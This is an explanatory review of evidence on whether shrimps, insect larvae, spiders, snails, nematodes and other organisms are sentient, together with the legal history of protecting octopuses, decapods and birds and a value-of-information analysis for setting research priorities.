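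Rebecca Meth and colleagues suggest a less dramatic explanation, that the size of these regions depends mainly on how much information an animal gets from smell. Whiteleg shrimps live in murky water and devote more of their brains to vision. They may also combine information elsewhere in the brain, as lobsters seem to. Biologists have also underestimated similar structures before. They once thought the mushroom bodies of insects handled only smell, but later found that they handle vision as well.

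Most of the behavioural evidence comes from other shrimps. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, a 2025 review by Robert Elwood, describes an early experiment on glass prawns, which are carideans. The researchers brushed one antenna of each prawn with water or with the local anaesthetic benzocaine. Five minutes later they pinched the same antenna or brushed it with acetic acid, caustic soda or water. Prawns that received acetic acid or caustic soda without the anaesthetic rubbed the antenna against the tank and pulled it through their small claws. Benzocaine reduced both activities. Pinching also made the prawns rub the antenna, but benzocaine did not reduce that rubbing, which would be unexpected if it had numbed the antenna. *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming* (2024) reports further evidence consistent with pain, from the eyestalks of the same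 species.

White shrimps, a penaeid species, failed to groom when tested with acid. Elwood objects that the test used only 17 to 24 animals in each comparison, against 144 in the glass prawn experiment, and hydrochloric acid instead of acetic acid, but he still finds the result hard to explain. White shrimps may not detect extreme acidity, in which case the test is not evidence about whether they feel heat or a cut. In whiteleg shrimps themselves, the best behavioural evidence concerns eyestalk removal. They swam less erratically afterwards if they had first received lidocaine, but Comstock pointed out that the drug may have made them drowsy.

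Research since 2021 has done little to fill this gap. In *Towards ‘humane’ shrimp slaughter*, Blary, Reverchon-Billot and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026 on sentience, pain and slaughter in shrimps and other decapods. They found only one peer-reviewed experimental article devoted entirely to whiteleg shrimps and conclude that whether these animals are sentient remains unresolved.

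That article is *Behavioural and neurological profiles after electrical stunning and cold shock*, by Somerville, Ellis and colleagues (2026). They recorded electrical activity from the brains of whiteleg shrimps during slaughter. Shrimps that received a brief electric stun lay still for minutes, but after the first 20 seconds their brain activity did not differ significantly from its level before the stun. A worker could therefore mistake a paralysed shrimp for an insensible one. In shrimps that went straight into ice slurry, brain activity fell below a tenth of its starting level after about 4 minutes at −2.5 °C and 9 minutes at 0 °C. At 2.5 to 5 °C, it took 28 minutes for four of the five animals to reach that level.

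Somerville and colleagues treat a fall below a tenth as insensibility, and suggest that farms could check for it by watching whether a stunned shrimp flips its tail when it enters the slurry. Blary and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that this level of brain activity corresponds to a loss of consciousness. They also cite an earlier experiment in which severed shrimp abdomens still moved their tails in ice slurry, so a tail flip need not involve the brain.

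These recordings help with the second condition for candidature, enough knowledge to design precautions, because they give regulators some reason to require colder slurry. But the experiment did not test whether shrimps feel anything before they become insensible, so penaeids still do not meet the first condition, a realistic possibility of sentience.

Recent work on shore crabs shows what kind of evidence could move whiteleg shrimps into a higher category. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, Barr and Elwood (2024) shocked crabs when they entered a dark shelter to escape the light. The crabs were less likely to use the shelter again if the shock had been strong and the light was dim, as would be expected if they were weighing one discomfort against the other. In 2021, Birch's team had only low confidence that true crabs make such trade-offs.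 In *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean*, Kasiouras, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) recorded how the central nervous system of shore crabs responds to pressure or acetic acid on their soft tissues. If whiteleg shrimps made the same trade-off, or came to prefer a place where they had received an anaesthetic, it would be hard to justify keeping them in a lower category than crabs.

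UK law covers penaeids, such as king prawns, because the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 includes every decapod. A Swiss ordinance instead uses the category of walking decapods, which leaves out carideans. The UK Act recognises king prawns as sentient, although Birch thinks the evidence is too weak to make them candidates. It leaves out bees and fruit flies, which he accepts as candidates. Including the prawns early does little harm, since the Act only affects how the government makes policy, but leaving out the insects is harder to justify.

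### Insect larvae

Insect farms mostly rear crickets, black soldier fly larvae and mealworms, which are beetle larvae. Birch's case for adult insects rests largely on the central complex. In fruit flies, researchers can make out an immature central complex in the third and last larval stage, and it becomes much more elaborate during metamorphosis.

The implications of this for farmed species are unclear, because insects vary widely in how many larval stages they have. A fruit fly has three, a black soldier fly has six, and a mealworm has between nine and twenty-four. A sixth-stage soldier fly larva may not have a brain like that of a third-stage fruit fly larva, and a newly hatched mealworm may not resemble one about to become a beetle. Adult flies met six criteria in the 2022 review of insect pain, but that result does not carry over to their larvae.

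Birch thinks it is safer to compare how likely animals are to be sentient than to judge whether any one of them is. An adult is more likely to be sentient than a larva, and a late larva more likely than an early one. Killing farmed larvae earlier would therefore make each one less likely to be sentient when it dies, but it could increase total suffering if they can suffer at that age. Younger larvae are smaller, so a farm that killed them at half the weight would need twice as many to produce the same amount of protein.

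Crickets fit the scheme less well because they have no larval stage. Their young look like small adults and gradually grow wings. Birch accepts only adult insects as candidates because young insects' brains are not fully developed until metamorphosis is complete. Crickets never go through that kind of metamorphosis, so a panel would have to examine the brains of young crickets directly.

To promote black soldier fly larvae, researchers would need to show that, in the stages farms rear, the central complex already performs functions such as tracking the body's movements and weighing the larva's needs. Behavioural evidence would also help, such as larvae tolerating more heat to get richer food. To meet the second condition, researchers would still have to find out which farming practices harm the larvae.

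### Spiders

The behaviour of spiders makes Birch hesitate more than that of snails does. Spiders have an integrative brain centre, the arcuate body, which resembles the insect central complex in some ways but not others. The most striking evidence of spiders' abilities comes from *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders.

Fiona Cross, Robert Jackson and colleagues placed a *Portia* spider on a platform from which it could see two walkways leading to prey. One had a gap too wide to jump. The spider looked over both and reliably took the complete one, even when it was more roundabout. Cross and Jackson think the spider plans its route by simulating the alternatives, as many researchers think rats do.

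Louise Barrett argues that the spider could manage this with three simple rules. It would keep scanning in one direction until it found a break in a horizontal line, then scan the other way, and then walk in the direction where it had looked longest. A spider following these rules would tend to choose the complete walkway without imagining either journey. Cross and Jackson reply that the rules do not explain why *Portia* takes the shorter of two complete walkways when both are available.

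A critic could always add another rule to account for that. Everyone agrees that the spider's brain computes a route, but they disagree about whether it simulates the journey or uses simpler rules. Behaviour alone may not settle this. In rats, brain recordings favour simulation, but researchers have no comparable recordings from *Portia*.

Cross and Jackson also tested the spider's memory. They let a *Portia* see its prey and get into position to attack, then hid the prey behind a shutter for 90 seconds. If they swapped in a different kind of prey during the wait, the spider was much less likely to attack when the shutter opened, whichever kind it had seen first. The spider seems to have remembered what it was hunting. Birch suggests it may instead have held the information in its body, by taking up a posture suited to the original prey and then finding that the posture did not match the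 new prey. Researchers could test this with the mazes they already use for bees, since a spider cannot keep track of where it has been in a maze by holding a pose.

People mostly affect other spiders, such as tarantulas, which many keep as pets, usually outside the protection of animal welfare law. Kurt Sladky, a professor of zoological medicine, reports that tarantulas pull away from a hypodermic needle and then rub the limb where it went in. He also finds that opioids dull their responses to harmful stimuli, though only at fairly high doses. These are a clinician's observations, not controlled experiments, but they are a good reason to run the experiments, because rubbing the site of an injury is one of the behaviours that counted as evidence of sentience in crabs.

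The evidence of planning in spiders comes from *Portia*, but the welfare risks concern tarantulas. *Portia* is a jumping spider that hunts by sight and has exceptionally good eyes, so its route-finding is weak evidence about tarantulas. Birch counts planning as evidence of sentience, but it doesn't show that anything feels good or bad to a spider. A controlled experiment in which injured tarantulas learned to prefer a place where they had received a painkiller would do more to support classifying them as sentience candidates than further evidence of *Portia* planning detours. It would also begin to show vets and owners how to treat them.

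### Snails, slugs and bivalves

Snail farming is growing in the UK and elsewhere, partly because some people see snails as a more sustainable source of protein than livestock. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has written that he finds it marvellous to lift a snail in his backyard and not know whether it is conscious. Birch wishes he could enjoy the uncertainty as much, but governments have to decide whether animal welfare law should cover snails.

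A gastropod's brain is a ring of three pairs of ganglia (clusters of nerve cells) around its gullet. The sea slug *Aplysia*, a common laboratory animal, has between 10,000 and 20,000 nerve cells. Some of these cells each have the volume of a fruit fly's entire brain, which is one reason not to judge sentience by brain size.

Gastropods are good at operant conditioning, which means learning to do something more often when it is rewarded and less often when it is punished. Sea slugs bite more if researchers reward them for biting. Pond snails come to the surface to breathe when the water is short of oxygen, but do so less often if researchers punish them for it. This looks like promising evidence of sentience, because Lina Skora and colleagues have found tentative evidence that people must be conscious of the stimuli to learn even fairly simple operant tasks.

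However, Skora's tasks were harder than the gastropods', because her volunteers had to learn different responses to different visual cues, whereas the gastropods only had to change how often they did one thing. Björn Brembs and colleagues produced this simpler learning in ganglia removed from near a sea slug's mouth, and even in single nerve cells from those ganglia, which fired more after a reward signal.

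A marker is useful only if sentient animals are more likely to show it than non-sentient ones. Suppose someone gives snails a 10% chance of being sentient. If nearly any animal with nerve cells can manage simple operant conditioning, seeing it in a snail should leave the estimate at about 10%. If snails pass a harder test that 60% of sentient animals would pass, but only 10% of non-sentient ones, the estimate should rise to 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the single-cell result weakens the marker and makes the old experiments uninformative, without being evidence against snail sentience.

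One harder test is trace conditioning, or learning across a gap in time. In a 1982 report of trace conditioning in pond snails, researchers presented a smell in the water, then rinsed the snails for 15 seconds before the next stimulus. Birch doubts that the rinse removed all of the smell. If some remained, there was no real gap to learn across. There is a similar problem with classical conditioning, in which an animal connects two stimuli that occur together, in *Aplysia*. It can learn to withdraw its gill this way even when only the gill area and one ganglion remain.

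To justify promoting snails, researchers could repeat the trace experiment with a light that switches off instantly, or test whether snails can learn to make one response to one cue and a different response to another, the task Skora gave volunteers. Evidence that snails prefer a place where they have received an anaesthetic would be even more persuasive. No one has looked systematically for any of this. Farmers would also need evidence about which conditions and killing methods harm the species they keep.

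Bivalves, such as mussels, oysters and scallops, are much further from the bar. They have a few scattered pairs of ganglia and nothing as brain-like as a snail's ring of ganglia. Birch found only a few studies showing that bivalves can adjust their behaviour, and the best known is about how scallops escape from starfish. A fixed reaction to a predator could produce most of that escape behaviour, so it adds little evidence of sentience.

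Birch does not include bivalves among his investigation priorities. They clearly meet the condition about human activity, because people farm them on a large scale. It is less clear whether more research could plausibly make them sentience candidates. Their nervous system is a reason for pessimism, but hardly anyone has done the research, and Birch cites no result that rules out their becoming candidates. His own definitions support a fair case for adding them, at a much lower priority than snails.

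### Nematode worms

Laboratories around the world use the nematode *C. elegans*, and UK law on animal experiments does not protect it. Most of its nerve cells, about 185, sit in a ring in its head. This ring, which researchers increasingly call a brain, combines information from different senses, supports learning, and goes through something like a sleep-wake cycle.

Some of the case for worm sentience comes from an experiment in which worms crossed a dangerously dry barrier to reach an attractive smell only if they were hungry enough. Researchers have traced this behavior to a very simple mechanism. A nerve cell that registers the worm's internal state inhibits a cell that detects threats, probably through a single connection, so the worm becomes less sensitive to dryness as it gets hungrier. This produces what looks like a trade-off between food and danger without the worm having to compare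 the value of the food with the harm from the barrier.

Birch thinks it is plausible that hermit crabs and bumblebees carry out some kind of internal evaluation. A crab deciding whether to abandon its shell has to register how good the shell is, and bumblebees choose between hot and cool feeders before they land on either. He sees no reason to think the worm evaluates anything in this way, as its behaviour seems to follow from what it senses at the moment.

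Andrews reads the evidence more generously. She grants that the trade-off is doubtful but says worms meet four of the eight criteria from the 2021 review, enough to count as "substantial" evidence of sentience. Her opponents dispute that worms meet some of the four.

| Criterion | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Much of what scientists know about nociceptors comes from this worm | Birch accepts this one |
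| Integrative brain regions | Circuits in the nerve ring send information from several senses to a shared location | Meghan Barrett argues that the complete wiring map shows no such regions |
| Analgesia | Morphine changes how quickly worms react to heat, and larger doses have a larger effect | The drug might slow the worm's reactions without relieving anything unpleasant |
| Associative learning | Worms learn to associate tastes, smells and temperatures with other events | The 2022 version of the criterion excludes simple pairings of stimuli that overlap in time |

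The worm's grade depends on which column a panel accepts. It meets four criteria on Andrews's count, two if a panel rejects brain regions and learning, and one on Birch's. The disagreement about brain regions is especially awkward because both sides appeal to maps of the same nervous system. Barrett's strict reading is reasonable, since a few connections that bring two senses together may not amount to a region. But Birch writes that the nerve ring combines several senses, which is hard to reconcile with his doubt that the worm meets any criterion beyond the first. The criterion needs a stated minimum level of integration.

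Birch does not think it would be absurd for worms to qualify. If they met many of the criteria, he would accept them as candidates rather than change the criteria. To test for the internal evaluation he finds missing, researchers could teach worms that one smell leads to rich food and another to poor food, then see whether equally hungry worms will cross a drier barrier for the first smell than for the second. Hunger could not explain such a difference, but researchers would still have to check that the smells themselves didn't alter the worms' sensitivity to dryness.

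Even a clear result would not meet the second condition, because researchers who wanted to treat their worms well would still have little idea what to change, apart from protecting them from heat and drying out.

### Plants and single-celled organisms

Birch classifies plants and single-celled organisms as neither sentience candidates nor investigation priorities, because he regards the idea that they are sentient as speculation without evidence. He does so even though farming affects plants at least as much as it affects animals, and medicine kills vast numbers of bacteria. Nobody has obtained results from plants like those from injured octopuses. Plants also have no brain, and Birch knows of nothing in them that could perform the function of the vertebrate midbrain, as structures in octopuses, crabs and insects may. He does not count plants' flexible growth as evidence of sentience, since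 sentience in animals results from development and does not guide it.

Arthur Reber, František Baluška and William Miller claim that bacteria fit the criteria from the 2021 review "very nicely" once references to nerves are removed. Birch checked the evidence and found that, for avoidance learning in single-celled organisms, Reber and Baluška had cited only Herbert Jennings's observations of the pond-dwelling organism *Stentor* from the early 1900s. Nobody has yet confirmed those observations to modern standards, and *Stentor* is not a bacterium. For decision-making, they cited a magazine article that playfully credited the gut bacterium *E. coli* with free will.

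Better experiments on *Stentor* would be useful, but simple avoidance learning would not be enough. Brembs's work on sea slugs shows that a single cell can learn from reward signals, yet few people would conclude that one nerve cell from a slug's mouth has feelings. The same standard should apply to a cell that lives on its own.

### Organoids and language models

Birch also classes brain organoids grown from human stem cells as investigation priorities. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), including Birch, class large language models the same way in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They asked nine models to play a game for points in which the highest-scoring choice came with a stated amount of pain, or a lower-scoring choice came with a stated amount of pleasure. Four of the models switched at least once from collecting points to avoiding pain or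 seeking pleasure when the stated intensity became high enough. The same switch in an animal would be some evidence of sentience, but a model trained on human writing may only be reproducing how people talk about pain. Keeling and colleagues therefore conclude that their results meet neither condition for candidature, though they think it would be reckless to dismiss the possibility of sentience. McClelland's 2026 assessment is less definite because any estimate for machines has wide margins of error.

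## Checking the bar against past decisions to protect animals

Lawmakers have several times protected animals before anyone could show that those animals feel pain. People who think those decisions were right have a reason not to demand much stronger evidence for crabs or flies. Fischer and colleagues make an argument of this kind about birds. The strength of such an argument depends on what evidence the lawmakers had and how much the protection cost.

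### The common octopus in British laboratories

Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires scientists to get permission for procedures that may cause an animal pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm. At first it protected only vertebrates, but ministers could add invertebrates. In 1991 two publications drew attention to cephalopods: the Institute of Medical Ethics report, which singled them out as the invertebrates most likely to be sentient, and a Universities Federation for Animal Welfare handbook on keeping them in laboratories. That October the MP Tam Dalyell asked what the government was doing about them. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, the Home Secretary had asked his advisers, the Animal Procedures Committee, to consider whether the Act should cover cephalopods.

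According to Hansard (1992), the committee concluded that there was not yet "definite scientific evidence" that cephalopods can experience pain or suffering. But most members thought there was enough doubt about one species, the common octopus (*Octopus vulgaris*), to give it "the benefit of the doubt". The government agreed, and the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act (Amendment) Order 1993* took effect that October, two years after Dalyell's question. It protects common octopuses once they can feed themselves.

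A 1994 note in the journal *Animal Welfare*, *Octopus vulgaris and Coturnix coturnix*, credits welfare groups and scientists with pressing for the change. The reason it gives is more confident than the minister's, that cephalopods were highly intelligent and "probably capable of suffering emotional distress". The minister's account is a better guide to the standard of evidence because he was reporting the committee's own conclusion. The committee used a standard close to Birch's, asking whether the doubt was serious enough to act on without requiring pain to be more likely than not.

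The committee applied this standard to one species at a time. In March 1994 an MP asked the government to stop scientists from using other octopus species in painful procedures. The minister refused because most of the committee thought that only the common octopus might be sentient enough (Hansard, 1994). A month later he confirmed that scientists needed no project licence to use other octopus species (Hansard, 1994). *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* extended protection to those species by adding "any living cephalopod". Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus* dates the wider protection to 2013, twenty years after the first order.

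The 1993 order had almost no effect on scientists. Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *Cephalopod research and EU Directive 2010/63/EU*, could find no report of anyone in the UK using common octopuses in a regulated procedure since the order. The case therefore shows that a serious doubt was enough to justify a rule that restricted hardly anyone, but ministers might not have accepted the same doubt if hundreds of laboratories had depended on octopuses.

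### Europe protects cephalopods and leaves out decapods

The European Union's 1986 directive on animal experiments also covered only vertebrates. When the European Commission set out to revise the directive, it asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) whether invertebrates could suffer. In November 2005, EFSA's panel concluded that cephalopods, decapods, lampreys and hagfish belonged in the same category as the animals already protected, because they have a pain system and can learn a good deal. EFSA's summary refers more cautiously to "some invertebrates".

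Kirkwood (2006), in *Royal Society comments on European Food Safety Authority Report*, describes an objection by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, that the panel had presented evidence about learning, memory and sensitivity without clearly showing that the animals could suffer. Kirkwood responded that no scientific test for suffering exists, so deciding which species can suffer is a matter of judgement. Campaigners were also making the case for protection at the time, and a 2005 report by the group Advocates for Animals argued that cephalopods and decapods can feel pain. A reviewer, in *The capacity of cephalopods and decapods to experience pain and suffering*, found the report thorough but unbalanced because it left out the opposing case.

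In November 2008 the Commission proposed covering all the groups the panel had named. Britain's Animal Procedures Committee, which had wanted to protect only one octopus species in 1992, now told the House of Lords that some cephalopods and decapods met many of the usual criteria for pain. Either these animals could feel pain, or the criteria were wrong and therefore poor evidence of pain in many other animals too. The committee also worried that it would be expensive to count all the invertebrates that laboratories use in environmental safety tests, sometimes in place of fish or mammals. It suggested regulating the research without requiring laboratories to report how many animals they used.

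The European Parliament's agriculture committee wanted to weaken the Commission's proposal, which said it was "necessary" to include certain invertebrates. In its April 2009 report (European Parliament, 2009), the committee changed "necessary" to "desirable", explaining that the original wording would bring in "very large numbers of animals that would not benefit". Its explanation included no finding that decapods cannot suffer. Another amendment, in Parltrack's *24 Amendments of Dominique VLASTO related to 2008/0211(COD)*, would apparently have cut the list of invertebrates to cephalopods alone.

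Doubts about the science also had some influence. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, the UK Parliament supported including cephalopods in 2009 but considered the evidence on decapods inconclusive.

The final directive, which the EU adopted in September 2010, left out decapods. In its assessment of the negotiations, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission complained that one of Parliament's amendments had narrowed the law "without taking into account the scientific knowledge available today" on sentience. It still accepted a text that covered no invertebrates except cephalopods because, according to a European Parliament summary, it was willing to compromise to get an early agreement. The rules applied from January 2013, seven years after the panel's opinion.

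Lampreys and hagfish qualified for protection as vertebrates, so no one had to decide whether the evidence about their feelings was good enough. The Commission had listed them as invertebrates, but the Animal Procedures Committee pointed out that London's Natural History Museum classes them as vertebrates, and the final directive does the same.

The different treatment of cephalopods and decapods is hard to justify by the evidence. In 2021, LSE's review found "no dramatic difference" in the quality or volume of evidence about the two groups, and recommended that any law covering cephalopods also cover decapods. The difference was slightly easier to justify in 2010, because some of the important experiments on crabs had not yet been done, but neither had Robyn Crook's experiment on injured octopuses. The directive also protects nautiluses, a little-studied group of cephalopods with shells.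 The 2026 update, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, reports with confidence that nautiluses meet only one of the eight criteria, while true crabs met five in the 2021 review.

Other countries made different choices. Smith and colleagues list New Zealand's 1999 Act, which covers octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters and crayfish, and Swiss law, which covers cephalopods and decapods. Norway's 2009 Act also covers honeybees, although it was passed thirteen years before the first systematic review of pain in insects.

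### Decapods enter British law

Decapods got another chance at legal protection when the UK left the European Union and the government promised a new law recognising animal sentience. The first draft of the bill covered only vertebrates. Campaigners, including Crustacean Compassion, wanted to add decapods and cephalopods, and members of Parliament proposed amendments to do so. Schnell and colleagues report that LSE's government-commissioned review, published in November 2021, informed the government's decision to extend the bill to both groups. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act became law in April 2022.

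Decapods gained recognition more than sixteen years after the European panel's opinion, but within five months of a new review. Better evidence explains part of the change. But the 2022 Act, which only affects how ministers make policy, also imposed much lighter requirements on people than the European directive would have.

The same review recommended, on the same evidence, adding both groups to the more demanding Animal Welfare Act 2006, but the government has not done so. As of January 2026, the law on animal experiments still did not cover decapods.

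According to LSE's review, a 2006 British order on animal transport covers all "cold-blooded invertebrate animals" and forbids transporting them in ways that cause injury or unnecessary suffering. Farmed snails in England have therefore had some legal protection during transport since 2006, even though Parliament left all invertebrates out of the Animal Welfare Act that same year. British lawmakers have never applied the same evidential bar across all these laws.

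### The argument from birds

Fischer and colleagues base their argument on the US Animal Welfare Act, which Congress extended in 1970 from a handful of species to warm-blooded animals, including birds. They ask how birds would have scored on the eight criteria at the end of 1969.

By then researchers had identified integrative brain regions in birds, tested how they responded to painkillers and other drugs, and trained them to avoid unpleasant events. Evidence of nociceptors was mixed. Nobody had tested whether birds protect an injury flexibly, weigh harm against reward, or value a painkiller when hurt. Most of the experiments used pigeons. Fischer and colleagues conclude with high confidence that birds as a class met three criteria, and found weaker evidence for two more.

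Flies and cockroaches now meet six criteria each, compared with three for birds on the evidence of 1969. Fischer and colleagues argue that if protecting birds was right on that evidence, it is hard to object to protecting animals that meet five criteria today. They also think it takes more evidence to justify a legal protection than a moral duty, because the law binds everyone and carries penalties. They conclude that if three criteria justified legal protection for birds, better evidence should at least give people a moral reason to be careful with insects.

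### When American law protected birds

The 1970 amendment did much less for birds than this argument suggests. Fischer and colleagues write that it set up reviews of research, veterinary inspections and reporting, but left out birds in research and farming. But the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that enforces the Act, writes in *Standards for Birds Not Bred for Use in Research* (2023) that Congress amended the Act in 2002 to narrow an existing exclusion of birds. After that, the exclusion applied only to birds bred for research.

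Even then, the department wrote no standards for birds. Animal welfare groups sued, and after an appeal court's opinion in 2020, a judge ordered the department to propose standards by February 2022. The final rules applied to existing licence holders from August 2023 and to new ones from February 2024. Before the rules applied, APHIS did not inspect businesses that only bred or exhibited birds. If its inspectors found birds in inhumane conditions while checking mammals at the same site, it told them to report this to the local or state authorities.

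The rules still leave out most captive birds. They do not cover poultry farmed for food or birds bred for research. They also exempt falconry, people who exhibit four or fewer birds of prey, and breeders who sell no more than 200 small birds a year.

Inspectors began enforcing standards for birds only in 2023, when the evidence was far better, so American lawmakers did not accept a large burden in 1970 on the basis of three criteria. There is also little sign that Congress was weighing evidence of sentience. Being warm-blooded is not a marker of sentience, and Crump points out that sentience researchers had no input into the original Act of 1966.

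Fischer and colleagues could reply that their argument doesn't depend on the history. They could ask whether it would have been right to inspect bird breeders in 1970 on the evidence available then, and most people would probably say yes.

### Whether approval depends on already believing that birds feel

Someone who says yes may be relying on a strong prior belief that birds feel, rather than on the experiments. Fischer and colleagues reply to this objection that it was much more reasonable in 1970 to think of birds as automata. Psychologists were still influenced by behaviourism, which avoided talk of inner feelings. Many people thought consciousness required language or a neocortex, and birds had a reputation for stupidity.

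This reply has some merit, but behaviourists avoided talk of feelings in rats as well as pigeons, so their influence doesn't show that people had special doubts about birds. Britain's first law regulating animal experiments, passed in 1876, already covered all vertebrates, including birds. People today also know how strong the evidence about birds became, and it is difficult to set that aside when judging what was reasonable in 1970.

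A bigger problem is that birds would have failed the five-criterion threshold in 1969, when they would have met only three criteria. Someone who thinks they deserved protection anyway must be relying on something besides the score, most obviously their similarity to mammals. If only the score counted and three criteria were enough for birds, nematode worms should be protected too, since Andrews counts four for them. Few people who approve of protecting birds would accept that, even if Andrews's disputed count turned out to be right.

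A prior belief can outweigh a score, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone in 1970 gave birds a 50% chance of being sentient before looking at any experiments, and thought the results were three times as likely if birds were sentient as if they were not. That person should then put the probability at 75%. Suppose someone today starts by giving flies a 5% chance, and thinks the results are nine times as likely if flies are sentient as if they are not. That person should put the probability at about 32%, which is lower than the figure for birds even though the evidence for flies is much stronger.

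The comparison with birds therefore doesn't show that the existing standard is enough to justify protecting insects. The case for protecting them may not need that comparison, because 32% would be more than enough for a realistic possibility in Birch's sense, and the case can rest on the evidence about insects.

The common octopus is a better precedent for them. It is an invertebrate with a brain very unlike ours, so the committee could not rely on similarity to mammals. The committee considered the evidence directly, found it inconclusive and recommended protection anyway. Anyone who approves of that decision accepts that inconclusive evidence about an invertebrate can justify a precaution, at least an undemanding one.

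### Why some cases moved and others stalled

Cost seems to explain the delays better than the strength of the evidence does.

| Case | Starting point | Outcome | Delay | Who would bear the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common octopus, UK research law | Question in Parliament, October 1991 | Protected from October 1993 | 2 years | Almost nobody |
| Decapods, UK Sentience Act | LSE review, November 2021 | Act passed in April 2022 | 5 months | Ministers making policy |
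| Cephalopods, EU research law | Expert opinion, November 2005 | Protected from January 2013 | 7 years | A small field of research |
| Decapods, EU research law | Expert opinion, November 2005 | Left out in 2010 | No protection | Laboratories, including those that run safety tests |
| Birds not bred for research, US | Act of Congress, 2002 | Standards applied from August 2023 | 21 years | About 6,000 to 8,000 businesses and other bodies |

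The figure for birds is APHIS's estimate of how many would be regulated for the first time. For cephalopods, Smith and colleagues found 370 papers from EU-based authors, published between January 2005 and September 2011, that reported work the directive would probably regulate. That is about 55 papers a year for the whole EU.

Five cases are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of other factors, but some opponents gave cost as their reason. The Ornithological Council, which represents scientists who study birds, says in *USDA releases final rule for regulations of birds* that it strongly believes in treating birds humanely. It objected to the rules solely because they were likely to burden researchers. More experiments on whether birds feel pain would not have answered that objection.

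Every invertebrate promoted in the table had first been the subject of an official review of the evidence. A review was not enough by itself, since the same European opinion supported protecting both cephalopods and decapods, but the EU protected only cephalopods. Timing also mattered. The EU was already revising its directive, partly because differences between national laws could distort trade, and the UK was already writing a sentience bill, so campaigners could ask for an amendment instead of a new law. For birds in the United States, Congress had already acted, but it took lawsuits to make the Department of Agriculture follow.

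Lawmakers can also withdraw protection. According to LSE's review, which reports high confidence that declawing causes suffering, the UK banned the declawing of crabs in 1986, but an EU regulation overrode the ban in 2000. At the end of 2021, the EU had no welfare standards for decapods in farming and fishing, and Eurogroup for Animals' *Decapod Crustaceans and Cephalopod Molluscs in EU Animal Welfare Legislation* (2021) called for rules on their transport, farming and slaughter.

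Birch's categories would have made the European decision on decapods more honest. The directive says it covers cephalopods because there is scientific evidence that they can suffer, so a reader could easily conclude that scientists had found none for decapods. If lawmakers had first accepted both groups as sentience candidates, they could still have decided that regulating experiments on decapods would cost too much. But they would have had to defend that judgment and consider cheaper precautions, such as the British committee's proposal to regulate the research without counting the animals.

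## Choosing which uncertain cases to study first

Money for studying investigation priorities is limited, so funders have to decide whether to study shrimps before snails, and which experiment on shrimps to run first. Economists approach such choices by estimating the value of information, which is how much a study can be expected to improve the decision that follows it.

### What a certain answer would be worth

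Suppose a ministry is considering a rule on shrimp slaughter. Let p be the probability that shrimps are sentient, H the harm the rule would prevent if they are, and C the cost of the rule in the same units. Adopting the rule now is worth pH − C on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. A sensible ministry picks the better option, which is worth max(0, pH − C).

If a study could reveal for certain whether shrimps are sentient, the ministry would introduce the rule only if they were. It would then gain H − C with probability p, and nothing otherwise. The value of the study is the improvement over deciding without it:

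Value of perfect information = p(H − C) − max(0, pH − C)

If H = 100 and C = 20, the rule breaks even at p = 0.2. At p = 0.1, the ministry would not act without the study. The study gives it a 10% chance of learning that it should act, which would gain it 80, so the study is worth 8. At p = 0.5, the ministry would act anyway, and the study gives it a 50% chance of saving the 20 that the rule costs, so the study is worth 10. At p = 0.2, where the two options are equally good, the study is worth 16. A study is worth most near the point where the decision would flip, which may be far from 50%.

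Health researchers use the same reasoning, as *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains. They multiply the benefit per person by the number of people the decision will affect, then compare the total with the cost of the study. British health officials can do this in pounds because they value a year of life in full health at about £20,000 to £30,000. Nobody has agreed a similar figure for shrimps, so anyone who puts H and C on one scale is making a value judgement.

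### What an imperfect test is worth

No experiment will show for certain whether shrimps are sentient. Suppose that 80% of sentient species pass a test and 10% of non-sentient ones do. Among 1,000 species that each have a 10% chance of being sentient, about 100 are sentient, and 80 of those pass. Of the 900 that are not sentient, 90 also pass. A species that passes has a 47% chance of being sentient (80 out of 170), which is enough to justify the rule. Acting on all 170 prevents 8,000 units of harm and costs 3,400, for a net gain of 4,600, or 4.6 for each species tested.

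| Probability of sentience | Best choice without a study | Value of a certain answer | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Do nothing | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10% | Do nothing | 8 | 4.6 |
| 20% | Either | 16 | 11.2 |
| 50% | Act | 10 | 1 |
| 60% | Act | 8 | 0 |

The test has no value if the starting probability of sentience is 2% or 60%, because neither result would change the ministry's decision. At 2%, even a pass would raise the probability only to 14%, too low to justify the rule. At 60%, a fail would still leave a 25% chance of sentience, so the ministry would act anyway. On these numbers, an official who thinks shrimps are probably sentient has no reason to wait for the test.

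### Results that nobody acts on

These figures assume that the ministry will act on what it learns. If industry opposition cuts the chance that a pass leads to the rule to one in four, the value of the test at p = 0.1 falls from 4.6 to about 1.2. This is a real risk, since the European Union did not protect decapods even though its own experts had recommended it.

Even a test that regulators act on may cost more than it is worth. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes an early analysis which found that lifetime cancer tests on rodents were not cost-effective for most chemicals. The analysis had the same structure as the imperfect test above, since a chemical either does or does not cause cancer in people and its test comes out positive or negative.

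The value of a study also depends on what else the decision-maker could do with the money. Clatterbuck, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, recommends calculating the value of research on sentience and suspects it is very high. Her illustrative figures show how much that value can vary. She compares three projects of similar cost. The first would add 40,000 units of welfare for people. The second would add 1,000,000 for shrimps if they are sentient, and the third would add 2,000,000 for chickens if they are. She gives shrimps a 10% chance of being sentient and chickens a 90% chance.

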